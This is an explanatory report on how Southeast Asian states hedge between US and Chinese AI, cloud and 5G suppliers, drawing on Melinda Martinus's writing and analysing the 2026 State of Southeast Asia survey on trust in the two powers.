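# Melinda Martinus on Southeast Asia between the United States and China in AI and digital technology

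## Melinda Martinus and the technology that the two powers offer Southeast Asia

Melinda Martinus is a Fellow at the ASEAN Studies Centre of the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research institute in Singapore. ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, is the region's intergovernmental organisation. Martinus grew up in Jakarta and studied urban planning, first at Tarumanagara University there and later at Columbia University in New York, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's profile, *Melinda Martinus*. She mainly researches climate governance and sustainable development. She also co-edits the State of Southeast Asia survey, the Centre's yearly online poll of officials, researchers, business people, civil society and media in the region. She thinks Southeast Asian states should buy technology from several suppliers and avoid aligning with either the United States or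 China.

Technology takes up a fairly small part of Martinus's work. In a January 2020 newspaper article, she wrote that China could help to build the region's smart cities but would first have to earn some trust. Her November 2020 article on 5G mobile networks, *Huawei and 5G* in the South China Morning Post, deals with the choice among rival suppliers. She later published a book chapter, *Smart City and Privacy Concerns During COVID-19* (2022), and a study of the region's network of smart cities, *Singapore's Role in City Diplomacy* (Martinus, 2025). She has published very little on AI. *Southeast Asia: Not Choosing Sides but Options* (Lin and Martinus, 2026), an article with her colleague Joanne Lin, mentions it in one clause, giving the Hiroshima AI Process, a Japanese-led effort on AI governance, as an example of a small group of countries cooperating on a single issue. The Centre's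 2026 paper on AI governance, *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*, is by Kristina Fong. Readers therefore have to infer Martinus's position on AI from what she wrote about networks and cities.

### ASEAN, consensus and hedging

ASEAN has had eleven members since Timor-Leste joined in October 2025. Bland (2026) reports in *Thriving in a Fragmented World* that together they have nearly 700 million people and an annual output of US$4.5 trillion. Bland also notes that trade among the members has made up only about 20 percent of their total trade over the past two decades. China and the United States are their two largest outside trading partners.

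ASEAN decides by consensus, so a proposal goes ahead only if no member objects. It has no body that could order a government to buy one company's equipment or ban another's. Participation in the ASEAN Smart Cities Network, which links 31 cities, is also voluntary, and Martinus found that projects with regional endorsement often still need central government approval. Slow decision-making is a current concern in the region. Singapore takes over the rotating chair for 2027, and the Lowy Institute's October 2026 commentary *Singapore's job as ASEAN chair* proposes a rule on who may act when consensus does not come in time.

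As a result, the choice between American and Chinese technology suppliers falls to eleven governments and a much larger number of telecoms companies, ministries and mayors, rather than to ASEAN.

Many Southeast Asian governments hedge, which means they keep useful ties with rival powers at once so that no single one can dictate terms. Political scientists distinguish hedging from balancing, where a state joins one power against the other, and from bandwagoning, where it sides with the stronger power. Hedging has drawbacks, since a government may run duplicate systems and may irritate both partners.

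Indonesia is a good example. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and cloud company, launched a training course for Indonesian officials in 2021. Microsoft promised the country US$1.7 billion of cloud and AI investment in April 2024. In July 2026 Airlangga Hartarto, Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, signed the founding agreement of a new AI organisation led by China. If one power withdrew a service or raised the price, Indonesia could turn to the other. It is hard to say how much of this is strategy, though, because a government that took the best offer each time, with no thought of insurance, would end up with much the same mixture.

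### What China offers

The Digital Silk Road is the digital part of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. It covers networks, undersea cables, cloud services, e-commerce and smart cities. Beijing has not officially defined it. Wang (2024), in *China's Digital Silk Road (DSR) in Southeast Asia*, reports that China scholars mostly treat it as an umbrella brand for many kinds of technology projects, and as a story that Beijing uses to promote its vision of the world.

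Wang, another ISEAS researcher, used a dataset from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, to count 176 such projects in Southeast Asia up to the end of 2020. Every country then in ASEAN had some. Indonesia, Singapore and Malaysia together had just over half, while Laos and Brunei had three each. Huawei led with 57 projects, followed by the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba with 29 and the equipment maker ZTE with 28. Private companies accounted for about four-fifths of the projects, whereas state-owned firms dominate the Belt and Road as a whole. Wang concludes that observers should not exaggerate the geopolitical motive, since these companies were looking for customers abroad long before the brand existed. That seems right about why the companies came, but it is less informative about what Beijing could do with the position they have built.

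Cloud services, which let a customer rent computing power and storage instead of owning machines, matter most for AI. Wang found that Chinese companies had built 43 data centres in the region, including 14 by Huawei Cloud and 10 by Alibaba Cloud. Singapore hosted 14 of the 43 and Indonesia 11. The count dates from the start of 2024 and is now too low. Alibaba Cloud, for example, opened a third data centre in Malaysia in July 2025.

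Training comes with the equipment. Huawei aimed to train 100,000 government officials in Indonesia over five years, and it set up a second programme there for more than 30 universities. These are launch figures, and Wang does not say how many people finished. The training makes commercial sense, though, because an official who has learned on one company's systems has a reason to keep using them.

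China also offers open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download a model, adapt it and run it on their own computers. Alibaba's research arm, DAMO Academy, publishes SeaLLMs, a family of models that handles Indonesian, Malay, Thai, Tagalog, Vietnamese, Khmer and Burmese, according to an article in The Edge Singapore. In November 2025, AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme, released a version of its regional model, Sea-Lion, built on Alibaba's Qwen, after earlier versions that used models from Meta and Google. Of the technology China offers, open-weight models leave users least dependent on the supplier, because a government can run Qwen on American chips in a data centre it controls, and Alibaba cannot switch off a downloaded copy.

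Beijing also works through ASEAN. In his *Keynote Speech for the World AI Conference* in Shanghai in July 2025, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn (2025), said ASEAN and China were well placed to lead together as centres of innovation. He pointed to the upgrade of their free trade agreement, which has a large digital component and which they signed that October.

### What the United States offers

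The American offer is mainly private money for cloud computing, plus access to chips that are hard to get elsewhere. Azhar's *Four ways for governments to balance data centre boom* cites the e-Conomy SEA 2025 report, which put Southeast Asia's installed data-centre capacity at 4,620 megawatts. Foreign technology giants have driven much of the growth (Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, 2026). Martinus's colleague Indira Zahra Aridati, in Eco-Business' *An intelligent trade-off*, puts AI-related investment in the region at more than US$30 billion for the first half of 2024.

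The table separates the sums companies have announced from what they have spent, because a company can take ten years to spend what it announces. The American figures come from the companies' announcements, ByteDance's figure for Malaysia comes from the Malaysian trade minister, and the two e-commerce figures come from Wang.

| Company | Place and purpose | Date | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
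| Alibaba | Lazada, a Singapore-based online retailer | July 2023 | US$845 million | Spent |
| TikTok (ByteDance) | Tokopedia, an Indonesian online marketplace | December 2023 | US$1.5 billion | Announced |
| ByteDance | AI hub in Malaysia | June 2024 | About US$2.1 billion | Announced |
| Microsoft | Cloud and AI in Malaysia | May 2024 | US$2.2 billion over four years | Announced |
| Google | Data centre and cloud region in Malaysia | May 2024 | US$2 billion | Announced |
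| Google | Data centres and other infrastructure in Singapore | Total to June 2024 | US$5 billion | Spent |
| Amazon | Cloud infrastructure in Singapore | Total to 2023 | S$11.5 billion | Spent |
| Amazon | Cloud infrastructure in Singapore | 2024 to 2028 | S$12 billion (about US$9 billion) | Announced |

By these figures, the American companies are well ahead in computing infrastructure, and two of the three Chinese sums went to online shopping. But the list is a selection and omits what Huawei and Alibaba spent on their data centres. Some of the announced investment has since produced working facilities, including the cloud regions Microsoft opened in Malaysia and Indonesia in May 2025.

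A data centre's ties to the United States or China are also not always obvious. Bridge Data Centres, which operates in Malaysia and Thailand, started in Singapore and has backing from Bain Capital of Boston. Fortune (2026) reports that Bain sold another data-centre firm, Chindata, to a Chinese-led consortium for $4 billion. Computer Weekly's *How STT GDC is cracking the Philippines datacentre market* reports that customers can choose between an Amazon facility and an Alibaba one in Manila.

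Southeast Asia has much less choice in advanced chips. Nvidia and a few other American companies design the processors that most large AI systems use, and the US government decides through export licences who may buy them. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped a Biden-era rule that would have limited sales to most of the world, including every ASEAN member. Officials in Washington still worried that chips were reaching China through third countries. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require permits for exporting American AI chips from its territory. Unlike someone who downloads Qwen, a buyer of these chips must therefore follow some of Washington's rules.

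The administration made exports a policy goal in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It wanted American companies to sell friendly countries every layer of AI technology, from chips and data centres to cloud services, models and applications. The Commerce Department would invite groups of companies to propose complete packages. The administration reasoned that countries unable to get American technology would build on a rival's and then be hard to win back. The plan also called for stricter enforcement of chip export controls, which conflicts somewhat with promoting exports in a region where many customers also do business with China.

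### Pax Silica and WAICO

Each power has since added an international grouping to its commercial offers. The American one, Pax Silica, began with a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. It aims to secure participating countries' supply chains for AI, semiconductors and critical minerals, and to compete with China in them. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the "Pax" in Pax Silica and Manila's Opportunity* describes a network that would start with rare earth mining. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (2025) said in a statement two days after the summit that Pax Silica's founding declaration is non-binding.

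Singapore was the only Southeast Asian country to join Pax Silica at the start. Ang (2025), in *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica*, describes the first members as the partners that Washington trusts most on AI. The Philippines became the thirteenth signatory in April 2026, according to the Malaysian news agency Bernama. By late June, the list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) had 21 names, including the European Union and India. No other ASEAN member had signed when the Asia Society reviewed the region's response in mid-2026. Its analysts explain the reluctance as hedging, because governments see membership as a bet on visible alignment with Washington as well as a way to obtain investment.

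The Philippines has the most concrete project to show for joining, though it is still mostly a plan. The two governments want to build an industrial zone on the island of Luzon at Clark, once one of the largest US bases overseas. Analysts in Radio Free Asia's *Proposed US-led tech hub in the Philippines will secure supply chains* (2026) call it a symbolic return. The site would cover 1,620 hectares and produce components for AI data centres. Liu (2026), in *The bill for Manila's Pax Silica 'development' is far from settled*, objects that the promised money and jobs have not arrived, while about 1,000 indigenous Aeta people already face displacement. Liu was writing in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with strong reason to criticise the project, but the Singapore broadcaster CNA also reported doubts about its benefits in October, in *Questions emerge over how Pax Silica initiative can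 benefit the Philippines* (2026).

China's grouping is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in that city in July 2025 as a way to make AI development more open and inclusive, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs names at least two ASEAN members, Laos and Indonesia, among the founders, along with Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan.

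WAICO is a formal intergovernmental organisation whose stated purposes are cooperation and global governance, so a member gets a seat and perhaps some technical help. Pax Silica is not based on a treaty, but it deals with factories, minerals and chips. A country can join both, at least on paper, since Kazakhstan appears on both lists.

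## Her case for using several suppliers in 5G and smart cities

Southeast Asian countries faced a similar choice between partners in 2020, when they were planning fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks. A 5G network has a core, which checks subscribers and routes their traffic, and a radio access network, the antennas and base stations that connect phones to the core. An operator can buy the core from one company and the radio equipment from another. Huawei and ZTE sold both, as did their main European rivals, Ericsson and Nokia. Martinus's two newspaper articles from 2020 discuss the market for 5G equipment and smart cities.

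### Smart cities and China's trust problem

The ASEAN Smart Cities Network began in 2018 with 26 pilot cities. It had 31 cities in Martinus's 2025 study and 38 in January 2026, by ASEAN's count. The network does not fund or regulate projects. Martinus explains that each city writes an action plan and presents it at annual meetings, where investors, technology companies and foreign governments look for projects to support. In an April 2020 commentary, Martinus (2020) gave two early results: Chonburi in Thailand was working with Yokohama in Japan on an industrial city, and Banyuwangi in Indonesia was developing online learning with the publisher John Wiley & Sons.

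South Korea, Australia, the United States and Japan have helped pay for the network. China pledged support in late 2019. In January 2020, Martinus argued in *China can boost Asean's smart-city dreams* that China had useful experience to share. ASEAN's medium-sized cities, such as Davao and Da Nang, were urbanising at more than 6 percent a year, and only Chinese cities came close to that rate. Chinese planners had also turned little-known cities into economic centres. Chengdu's annual output, for example, rose from US$137 billion in 2012 to US$206 billion in 2017. Huawei had just opened a US$10 million AI laboratory in Singapore, where it planned to train thousands of developers.

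Martinus explained why the region might be wary of this help. China was in dispute with four ASEAN members over the South China Sea, and Vietnamese protesters had boycotted Chinese products after a Chinese oil rig entered contested waters in 2014. Critics said that dams on the Mekong, many of them Chinese-funded, blocked fish migration and deprived farmland of water. Others warned that Belt and Road loans were a debt trap. She wrote that China appeared for the time being to be "a revisionist power threatening Asean stability", and that it might begin to close the trust gap by helping the smart cities.

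These reasons have little to do with technology. In this article, Martinus ties trust to how China behaves as a neighbour and does not discuss whether a Chinese company's cameras or networks could leak data. Her 2025 study raises that problem in its account of a 2018 controversy in the Philippines over plans for Huawei to supply a CCTV system for Davao and Metro Manila. Supporters expected better public safety, while opponents worried about cybersecurity, privacy and Chinese influence over critical infrastructure.

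### The argument about 5G

Martinus published *The Intricacies of 5G Development in Southeast Asia* on 13 November 2020, and the South China Morning Post ran an extract five days later. She argues that the pandemic showed governments how urgently their economies needed to go digital. They wanted companies with a strong record to build the networks. But surveillance was a concern, and the first Trump administration's restrictions on Chinese technology made operators aware that they needed to diversify. Several began to consider suppliers other than Huawei.

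She expected competition among large technology companies to cause more disputes over cybersecurity. ASEAN should therefore look for ways to standardise the security rules that vendors have to meet, and to spread its risks. It should also keep its markets open, fair and competitive, so that its members remain credible in other areas of technology.

Her examples come from three countries:

- In Singapore, Singtel chose Ericsson, while M1 and StarHub chose Nokia. The minister responsible, S. Iswaran, said the country had not excluded any vendor.
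- Axiata, a Malaysian group, said it would select two vendors.
- Globe Telecom in the Philippines planned to get one-fifth of its 5G equipment from companies other than Huawei.

These operators were diversifying to very different degrees. Singapore diversified as a country, but each of its nationwide networks had a single core supplier. *5G and Techno-Nationalism* (Jayakumar and Harjani, 2020) reported that Huawei kept a small role there because a newer operator, TPG Telecom, chose it for localised networks. Axiata planned to divide the work among suppliers within its own business. Globe would still depend on Huawei for four-fifths of its equipment, so losing Huawei would have crippled its plans. Martinus concluded that Huawei and ZTE continued to dominate the region's market, although Ericsson and Nokia were making significant inroads. ORF's *Indo-Pacific 5G survey* similarly found that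 Singapore mixed vendors under its own security standards, while Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines relied heavily on Chinese ones.

A second supplier helps against high prices and sanctions, but it does not stop either company from spying through the equipment it has installed. Martinus's answer to spying therefore has to be the common compliance system, which is the least developed part of her argument. The newspaper article does not specify which tests a vendor would have to pass or who would run them.

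### What people preferred and what operators bought

*The State of Southeast Asia* (Tang, Hoang and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 1,308 people from the ten countries then in ASEAN and asked which companies they would prefer to build their country's 5G network. Martinus was not yet a co-author of the survey. Samsung came first with 39 percent, according to Sim in *5G*. A quarter preferred Chinese companies and 13 percent preferred American ones. Geddie, reporting for Reuters, adds that Chinese companies also ranked above European ones and came first in Laos, Cambodia and Malaysia.

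Operators' purchases did not match the survey respondents' preferences. Ten months after the survey came out, Martinus found that neither Samsung nor the American companies Altiostar, Cisco and Qualcomm had a significant presence in supplying the region's 5G infrastructure. The European companies, which respondents had ranked below the Chinese ones, were gaining ground.

According to the survey report, a 5G contract could be seen as "a vote of confidence and trust in the developer's country". The survey's figures make that doubtful. The Lowy Institute noted that only 16.1 percent of respondents believed China would do the right thing for global peace, security, prosperity and governance. If everyone answered both questions, at least 9 percent of the sample must have preferred a Chinese supplier without trusting China. By contrast, 30.3 percent trusted the United States, more than twice the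 share that preferred an American supplier.

Respondents probably considered price and quality as well as politics, and few were in a position to buy a network. An operator also has to consider the equipment it already owns. One maker's radio equipment may not connect to another's, a problem ASEAN (2022) discussed in its best-practice guide to 5G, so switching can mean replacing a lot of working hardware. The survey is therefore decent evidence of companies' reputations in 2020, but a poor guide to who would win the contracts.

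### Can a buyer check a vendor?

Donald Emmerson, a Southeast Asia specialist at Stanford University, had doubted that compliance checks could settle the matter even before Martinus wrote. He argued in *Can Trust Be Verified?* (2019), a commentary for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, that a buyer who inspected Huawei's code would need to inspect it again after every software update. Someone would have to pay for the inspections, and the inspectors might need proprietary knowledge. Even if an inspection were perfect, Chinese security agencies could ask for access at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen, and Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law obliges companies to cooperate.

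Emmerson still thought checks were worthwhile. Britain had a centre that examined Huawei's products, and in March 2019 the centre's oversight board reported "serious and systematic defects" in the company's software engineering. Emmerson suggested that Southeast Asian governments draw on that work for a checklist of tests and also consider how far the law restrains a vendor's home government. On one index of such restraints, Finland ranked 3rd of 126 countries, Sweden 4th and China 119th.

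This is a problem for Martinus's proposal. If ASEAN tested only the equipment, Huawei could pass by fixing its software but would still be subject to Chinese law. If ASEAN also graded vendors' home governments, China would probably fail, and the market would no longer be as open as she wants. Cambodia and Laos would also be unlikely to accept such a test, and ASEAN needs every member's consent. A common standard could realistically and usefully protect the region against bad engineering, but it could do little about access by vendors' home governments.

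In Fulcrum's *Pushing Back Against China's Digital Order*, Charles Dunst of the consultancy Eurasia Group argued in late 2020 that the choice of 5G providers was too narrow a concern because China was also exporting its rules for the internet. Cambodia's government had proposed a cybersecurity law that would let it listen to calls and intercept emails, and it planned to route all web traffic through a Chinese-style firewall. Using several suppliers would not prevent this, since a government can censor the internet over Ericsson's equipment too. But the Cambodian example suggests that the main decision was the Cambodian government's. Dunst does not show that buying from Huawei led to the law, and he only suspects that Beijing can read the data on Chinese-built networks.

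Supporters of the region's approach reply that governments understand the risks and have more pressing needs. Manoj Harjani and Gatra Priyandita make this case in RSIS's *What's Next for 5G in Southeast Asia* (November 2023). Huawei and ZTE can charge as much as 30 percent below the market rate and also offer training. Indonesian cybersecurity officials were well aware of the dangers, yet the country had become a major market for Chinese equipment. Harjani and Priyandita thought Western governments should stop lecturing and help pay for alternatives.

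This explains why governments accept the risk, but does not reduce it. If the Chinese bid really is 30 percent cheaper, an operator that gives part of its network to Ericsson is paying extra to limit its risk, which poorer countries are less able to afford.

### How the networks turned out

Vietnam has changed the most since 2020. That year it joined Washington's "Clean Network" initiative and committed to keeping Huawei and ZTE equipment out of its 5G network, according to Guarascio and Nguyen (Reuters, March 2026). Ericsson and Nokia won the contracts for the core. In April 2025, however, a consortium that included Huawei won a US$23 million contract for 5G equipment, and ZTE later won at least two antenna contracts, together worth more than US$20 million. Reuters could not establish whether the new American tariffs had influenced the decisions (*Huawei, ZTE seal 5G deals in Vietnam after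 US tariffs*, 2025). A person at Viettel, the army-owned operator, said Chinese technology was cheaper.

By March 2026 the third-largest operator, Mobifone, was also in talks with Chinese companies. Two people briefed on its plans told Guarascio and Nguyen that the new equipment would go outside the big cities. Western officials had already discussed whether Vietnam could seal off the areas with Chinese equipment from the rest of the network. Sealing them off may not work well, because 5G antennas process data themselves, whereas 4G antennas mostly passed it to the core. A telecoms lawyer told Reuters that antenna suppliers could still access network data.

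Vietnam now buys from Chinese, European and American companies, and Huawei has lost several of its bids, so the competition seems real. This is close to what Martinus recommended, although Vietnam has diversified by buying more from Huawei, while in 2020 diversification mostly meant buying less from it. US officials warned a Vietnamese delegation in February 2026 that relying on untrusted suppliers could jeopardise future American investment. Losing that investment may offset some of what Vietnam saves on antennas.

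Malaysia uses different suppliers for its two 5G networks. Digital Nasional Berhad, which built the first, works with Ericsson. U Mobile, which is building the second, signed agreements with Huawei and ZTE in April 2025, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Malaysia's U Mobile signs MoU's with Huawei and ZTE* (2025). A Malaysian bank has also agreed to provide RM400 million (US$97.6 million) in financing for Huawei's radio equipment in that network, according to Tanner's *Huawei lands US$97.6m Shariah-compliant facility from MBSB for U Mobile rollout*.

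In 2024, 5G accounted for 9.4 percent of mobile subscriptions in Southeast Asia and Oceania, compared with 23.1 percent in India, Nepal and Bhutan, according to *Leveraging 5G to Accelerate AI-Driven Transformation in ASEAN* (Vu 2025). The study was supported by Qualcomm, an American chipmaker that sells 5G technology. In some places, 5G coverage has grown faster than its use. Vietnam's networks now reach 90 percent of its population, according to Tanner's *Vietnam accelerates 6G plans as 5G reaches 90% population coverage*. Operators will keep buying equipment for years, so the mix of suppliers could change again.

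### What ASEAN agreed

ASEAN has adopted advice on 5G but no common standard that vendors must meet. Its digital ministers endorsed 5G guidelines in January 2022. The accompanying guide recommends choosing safe vendors and not depending too much on one manufacturer, much as Martinus had suggested. It leaves each country to decide which vendors are safe and mainly describes what the United States, the European Union and Japan do.

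The guide presents Open RAN as the most promising option. Open RAN is a set of shared technical standards that lets an operator combine radio hardware and software from different makers, which would make it much easier to add a second supplier. However, established vendors hold most of the important patents, and replacement products may lack features. Harjani and Priyandita also warned that the equipment was expensive and that many countries might be unable to afford regular testing.

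Progress on smart cities has been slower. In its cybersecurity strategy for 2026 to 2030, ASEAN (2026) counted 17 of the previous five years' 19 initiatives as complete by June 2025. The regional security guidelines for smart cities were one of the two unfinished initiatives. City governments buying cameras and sensors therefore still have less regional guidance than telecoms companies, although they usually employ fewer engineers.

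Countries still handle testing nationally. Cenerva's *DNB and Cybersecurity Malaysia will establish a National 5G Cybersecurity Testing Center* reported that Malaysia, for instance, planned its own centre. Laos or Cambodia would find one harder to afford. A shared ASEAN laboratory could examine each product once and publish the results for all eleven members, leaving each government free to choose its own vendors. This would be a modest version of what Martinus proposed, and ASEAN could probably agree on it more easily than on a common list of approved companies.

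## What the State of Southeast Asia survey shows about trust in the two powers

The State of Southeast Asia survey, which Martinus helps to write, is a widely followed measure of how the region's officials and professionals see Washington and Beijing. For the 2026 edition, Lin, Martinus and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,008 people online between 5 January and 20 February. Most of the questions are about diplomacy, trade and security, so the answers show how willing respondents are to rely on either power in general, and only indirectly how willing they are to buy its technology.

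### Who answers and how the answers count

The researchers use purposive sampling, choosing people for their position rather than at random. Respondents also had to show some knowledge of ASEAN and an interest in current affairs. They are elites only in a loose sense, though commentators usually call them that. Of the sample, 42.9 percent came from the private sector and 21.1 percent from governments, and about two in five respondents were 35 or younger.

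The mix of respondents also changes from year to year. In the 2024 edition, by Seah, Lin, Martinus and colleagues, government officials made up 26.0 percent of the Indonesian respondents and the private sector 21.5 percent. By 2026 the officials' share fell to 11.9 percent and the private sector's rose to 42.4 percent. The researchers adjust the regional results for country but describe no adjustment for profession, so part of any change in Indonesian opinion may come from the change in respondents' professions.

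The survey gives each of the eleven countries equal weight in the regional average because each member has an equal say in ASEAN. About 67 people answered from Timor-Leste and 246 from Singapore, so one Timorese answer counts about 3.7 times as much as one Singaporean answer.

### The forced choice

In the survey's most quoted question, respondents choose which power ASEAN should align itself with if it had to pick one. They cannot answer "neither". The table shows their choices beside the share who said they trusted the United States.

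| Year | Chose China | Chose the United States | Trusted the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 38.9% | 61.1% | 54.2% |
| 2024 | 50.5% | 49.5% | 42.4% |
| 2025 | 47.7% | 52.3% | 47.2% |
| 2026 | 52.0% | 48.0% | 44.0% |

In 2024, support for China rose by 15 to 20 points in each of the three Muslim-majority members, Indonesia, Malaysia and Brunei, according to the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute (2024). The war in Gaza, which respondents across the region named as their top geopolitical concern that year, was probably a major reason. The institute also pointed to Washington's failure in November 2023 to deliver the digital trade part of its economic framework for the Indo-Pacific because of opposition in Congress.

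The survey's results can also become outdated quickly. The Diplomat's *The Latest 'State of Southeast Asia' Survey is a Time Capsule* (2025) made this complaint about the 2025 edition, whose respondents answered before President Trump announced tariffs on all countries that April. Similarly, the 2026 survey closed eight days before the US-Israeli war on Iran began, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Pushing Southeast Asia Toward China* (2026) argues that the war has since damaged America's position further.

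China would still have won a majority in 2026 without Timor-Leste, which entered the regional average for the first time that year. Across all eleven countries, an average of 52.0 percent of respondents chose China. In Timor-Leste, 58.2 percent did, and the other ten countries averaged about 51.4 percent.

Weighting did not create the majority either. If every respondent counted equally, China's share would be about 52.4 percent.

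The result is still very close. The survey's margin of error can't be calculated because its sample was purposive, but a random sample with the same country sizes and weights would have a margin of about 2.2 points either way, enough to cover a tie. Analysts cited in The Nation's *ASEAN survey finds China overtaking US as strategic partner* rightly warned against reading the result as a "wholesale strategic pivot" to Beijing.

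The country results vary much more than the regional ones. The trust columns below combine respondents who were "confident" and "very confident" that a power would do the right thing for the world.

| Country | Chose China, 2025 | Chose China, 2026 | Trusted China, 2026 | Trusted the United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brunei | 55.0% | 53.5% | 55.5% | 54.2% |
| Cambodia | 43.0% | 39.0% | 55.0% | 55.5% |
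| Indonesia | 72.2% | 80.1% | 36.0% | 17.3% |
| Laos | 51.0% | 49.7% | 60.7% | 53.6% |
| Malaysia | 70.8% | 68.0% | 36.1% | 26.8% |
| Myanmar | 42.3% | 38.6% | 41.8% | 53.9% |
| Philippines | 13.6% | 23.2% | 15.2% | 56.4% |
| Singapore | 47.1% | 66.3% | 36.6% | 15.1% |
| Thailand | 55.6% | 55.0% | 39.8% | 39.2% |
| Timor-Leste | 40.9% | 58.2% | 34.3% | 62.6% |
| Vietnam | 26.5% | 40.8% | 27.2% | 48.9% |

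Indonesia and the Philippines are 57 points apart in their support for China. Among the ten older members, support for China rose between 2025 and 2026 in Singapore, Vietnam, the Philippines and Indonesia and slipped in the other six. It changed most in Singapore. Only 38.5 percent of Singaporean respondents had chosen China in 2024, according to figures compiled by MP-IDSA, an Indian defence think tank. If Singapore had stayed at its 2025 level, the ten older members would have averaged 49.5 percent for China in 2026, just short of a majority.

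### Why respondents trust or distrust each power

Japan is the most trusted of the five powers in the survey, at 65.6 percent, followed by the European Union at 55.9 percent. 44.0 percent of respondents trust the United States and 39.8 percent trust China, with India just behind. About 35 percent distrust the United States and almost the same share distrust China, while only 15.7 percent distrust Japan. In 2024 half of the respondents distrusted China, but in 2026, for the first time, more trusted it than distrusted it.

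Trust in the United States also fell more than the published averages show. The average fell from 47.2 to 44.0 percent, but only the second figure includes Timor-Leste, where 62.6 percent trust the United States. Among the ten older ASEAN members, trust fell to about 42.1 percent. Trust in China among the same ten rose from 36.6 to about 40.4 percent, leaving the two powers less than two points apart.

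The researchers also asked people for their main reason. Of those who trust China, 47.8 percent cited its economic resources and political will to lead, and 22.4 percent called it a responsible country that respects international law. Those who trust the United States mainly cited its resources and will (32.5 percent) or its military power (31.4 percent). Among those who trust Japan, the most common reason was its respect for international law, at 41.4 percent. Much of the trust in the two big powers is therefore a belief that they are able to lead, and less a belief that they would treat a smaller partner fairly.

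People's reasons for distrusting the two powers have become more alike. Among those who distrust China, 43.8 percent fear that it could use its economic and military power against their country. The same fear is now the main reason for distrusting the United States, at 35.0 percent, up from 26.6 percent in 2025. The most common reason that year was that domestic affairs distracted Washington, a worry that might lead a government to want more American involvement. Fear of American power instead gives it a reason to limit how much it depends on American suppliers.

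### How the more trusted power can lose

More respondents trust the United States than China, but a majority picks China when they have to choose between the two. These answers are compatible because respondents rate their trust in each power separately and can trust both or neither.

If everyone who trusts only one of the two powers also chose it, this group would put the United States ahead by 4.2 points, the difference between 44.0 and 39.8. China finished 4.0 points ahead, so on that assumption the people who trust both powers or neither must have favoured China by a margin equal to 8.2 percent of the whole sample. The published tables do not show how individuals combined their answers, so this calculation only illustrates how people who trust both powers or neither could have decided the result.

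In Indonesia, 17.3 percent of respondents trust the United States and 36.0 percent trust China, so at least 46.7 percent trust neither. Since 80.1 percent chose China, at least 44 percent chose it without saying that they trusted it. Many of them were presumably picking the power they distrusted less, as 61.8 percent of Indonesian respondents distrust the United States and 39.8 percent distrust China.

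Averaging across countries also explains part of the puzzle. In nine of the eleven countries, the more trusted power also won the forced choice, although the difference in trust was tiny in Brunei, Cambodia and Thailand. The exceptions are Laos, a very narrow one, and Timor-Leste, where trust in the United States is nearly twice as high as trust in China but most respondents still chose China. High trust in the United States in the Philippines, Vietnam and Timor-Leste raises its regional average, while China's lead in Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore is much larger on the forced choice than on trust.

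The two questions also differ because trust concerns a power's contribution to the world, while the forced choice concerns what ASEAN should do under pressure, and trade probably weighs more in that choice. Respondents had more confidence in China than in the United States to champion free trade (21.3 against 14.8 percent), but more confidence in the United States to uphold international law (22.3 against 13.6 percent). Joanne Lin suggests in Fulcrum's *A Harder Balance to Keep in Southeast Asia* that the result reflects discomfort with Washington's unpredictable trade policy and its transactional treatment of partners.

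The answers about tariffs support Lin. Among respondents who expected relations with the United States to improve, 43.4 percent said that sanctions, tariffs and other trade measures could spoil their good impression of the country, up from 21.3 percent in 2025. Military ties have held up better, and 42.7 percent of all respondents were still confident in the United States as a strategic partner and provider of security.

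### Influence and worry

Respondents see China as more influential in the region than the United States. A majority, 55.9 percent, consider China the most influential economic power, while 15.3 percent choose the United States. The gap is smaller for political and strategic influence, with 40.0 percent choosing China and 29.9 percent choosing the United States.

Most respondents who named China or the United States as the leading power were worried about its growing influence. For China, the share was 55.4 percent among those who named it the leading economic power and 66.1 percent among those who named it the leading political power. For the United States, the shares were 53.8 and 56.8 percent. In 2025, most people who named the United States had still welcomed its influence.

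Journalists can easily misread these percentages, because the researchers put the question about worry only to people who had named that power as the most influential. The 53.8 percent describes 314 people, not the whole sample. The figure also weights countries equally, so the answers of about seven Timorese respondents who named the United States as the leading economic power count for as much as those of about 47 Singaporeans. The weighting made little difference here, since counting all 314 people equally gives about 53 percent. But the country figures for such small groups mean very little.

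Respondents who expected better relations with China most often said that interference in their country's domestic affairs, including through social media, could spoil their good impression of it. That answer drew 30.3 percent, slightly more than China's conduct in the South China Sea and on the Mekong.

### What respondents would prefer to a choice

Only 6.3 percent of respondents thought ASEAN had to choose between the United States and China. A majority, 55.2 percent, said it should respond to the rivalry by strengthening its own resilience and unity to fend off pressure from both powers. Another 24.1 percent wanted it to continue siding with neither, and 14.4 percent wanted it to look for third parties.

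This is the survey's best support for Martinus's view, but it is limited because hardly anyone would object to resilience and unity, and the question leaves out what countries might have to give up for them. Someone who chose this answer could favour buying from several suppliers or building more at home.

The researchers also asked which partner ASEAN should turn to if it wanted to hedge against the rivalry. The European Union came first with 37.7 percent and Japan second with 34.2 percent. Australia, India, Britain and South Korea each had less than 10 percent. Here too, preference did not always match trust. Indonesian respondents put the European Union first, although slightly more of them distrust it (40.3 percent) than trust it (37.3 percent).

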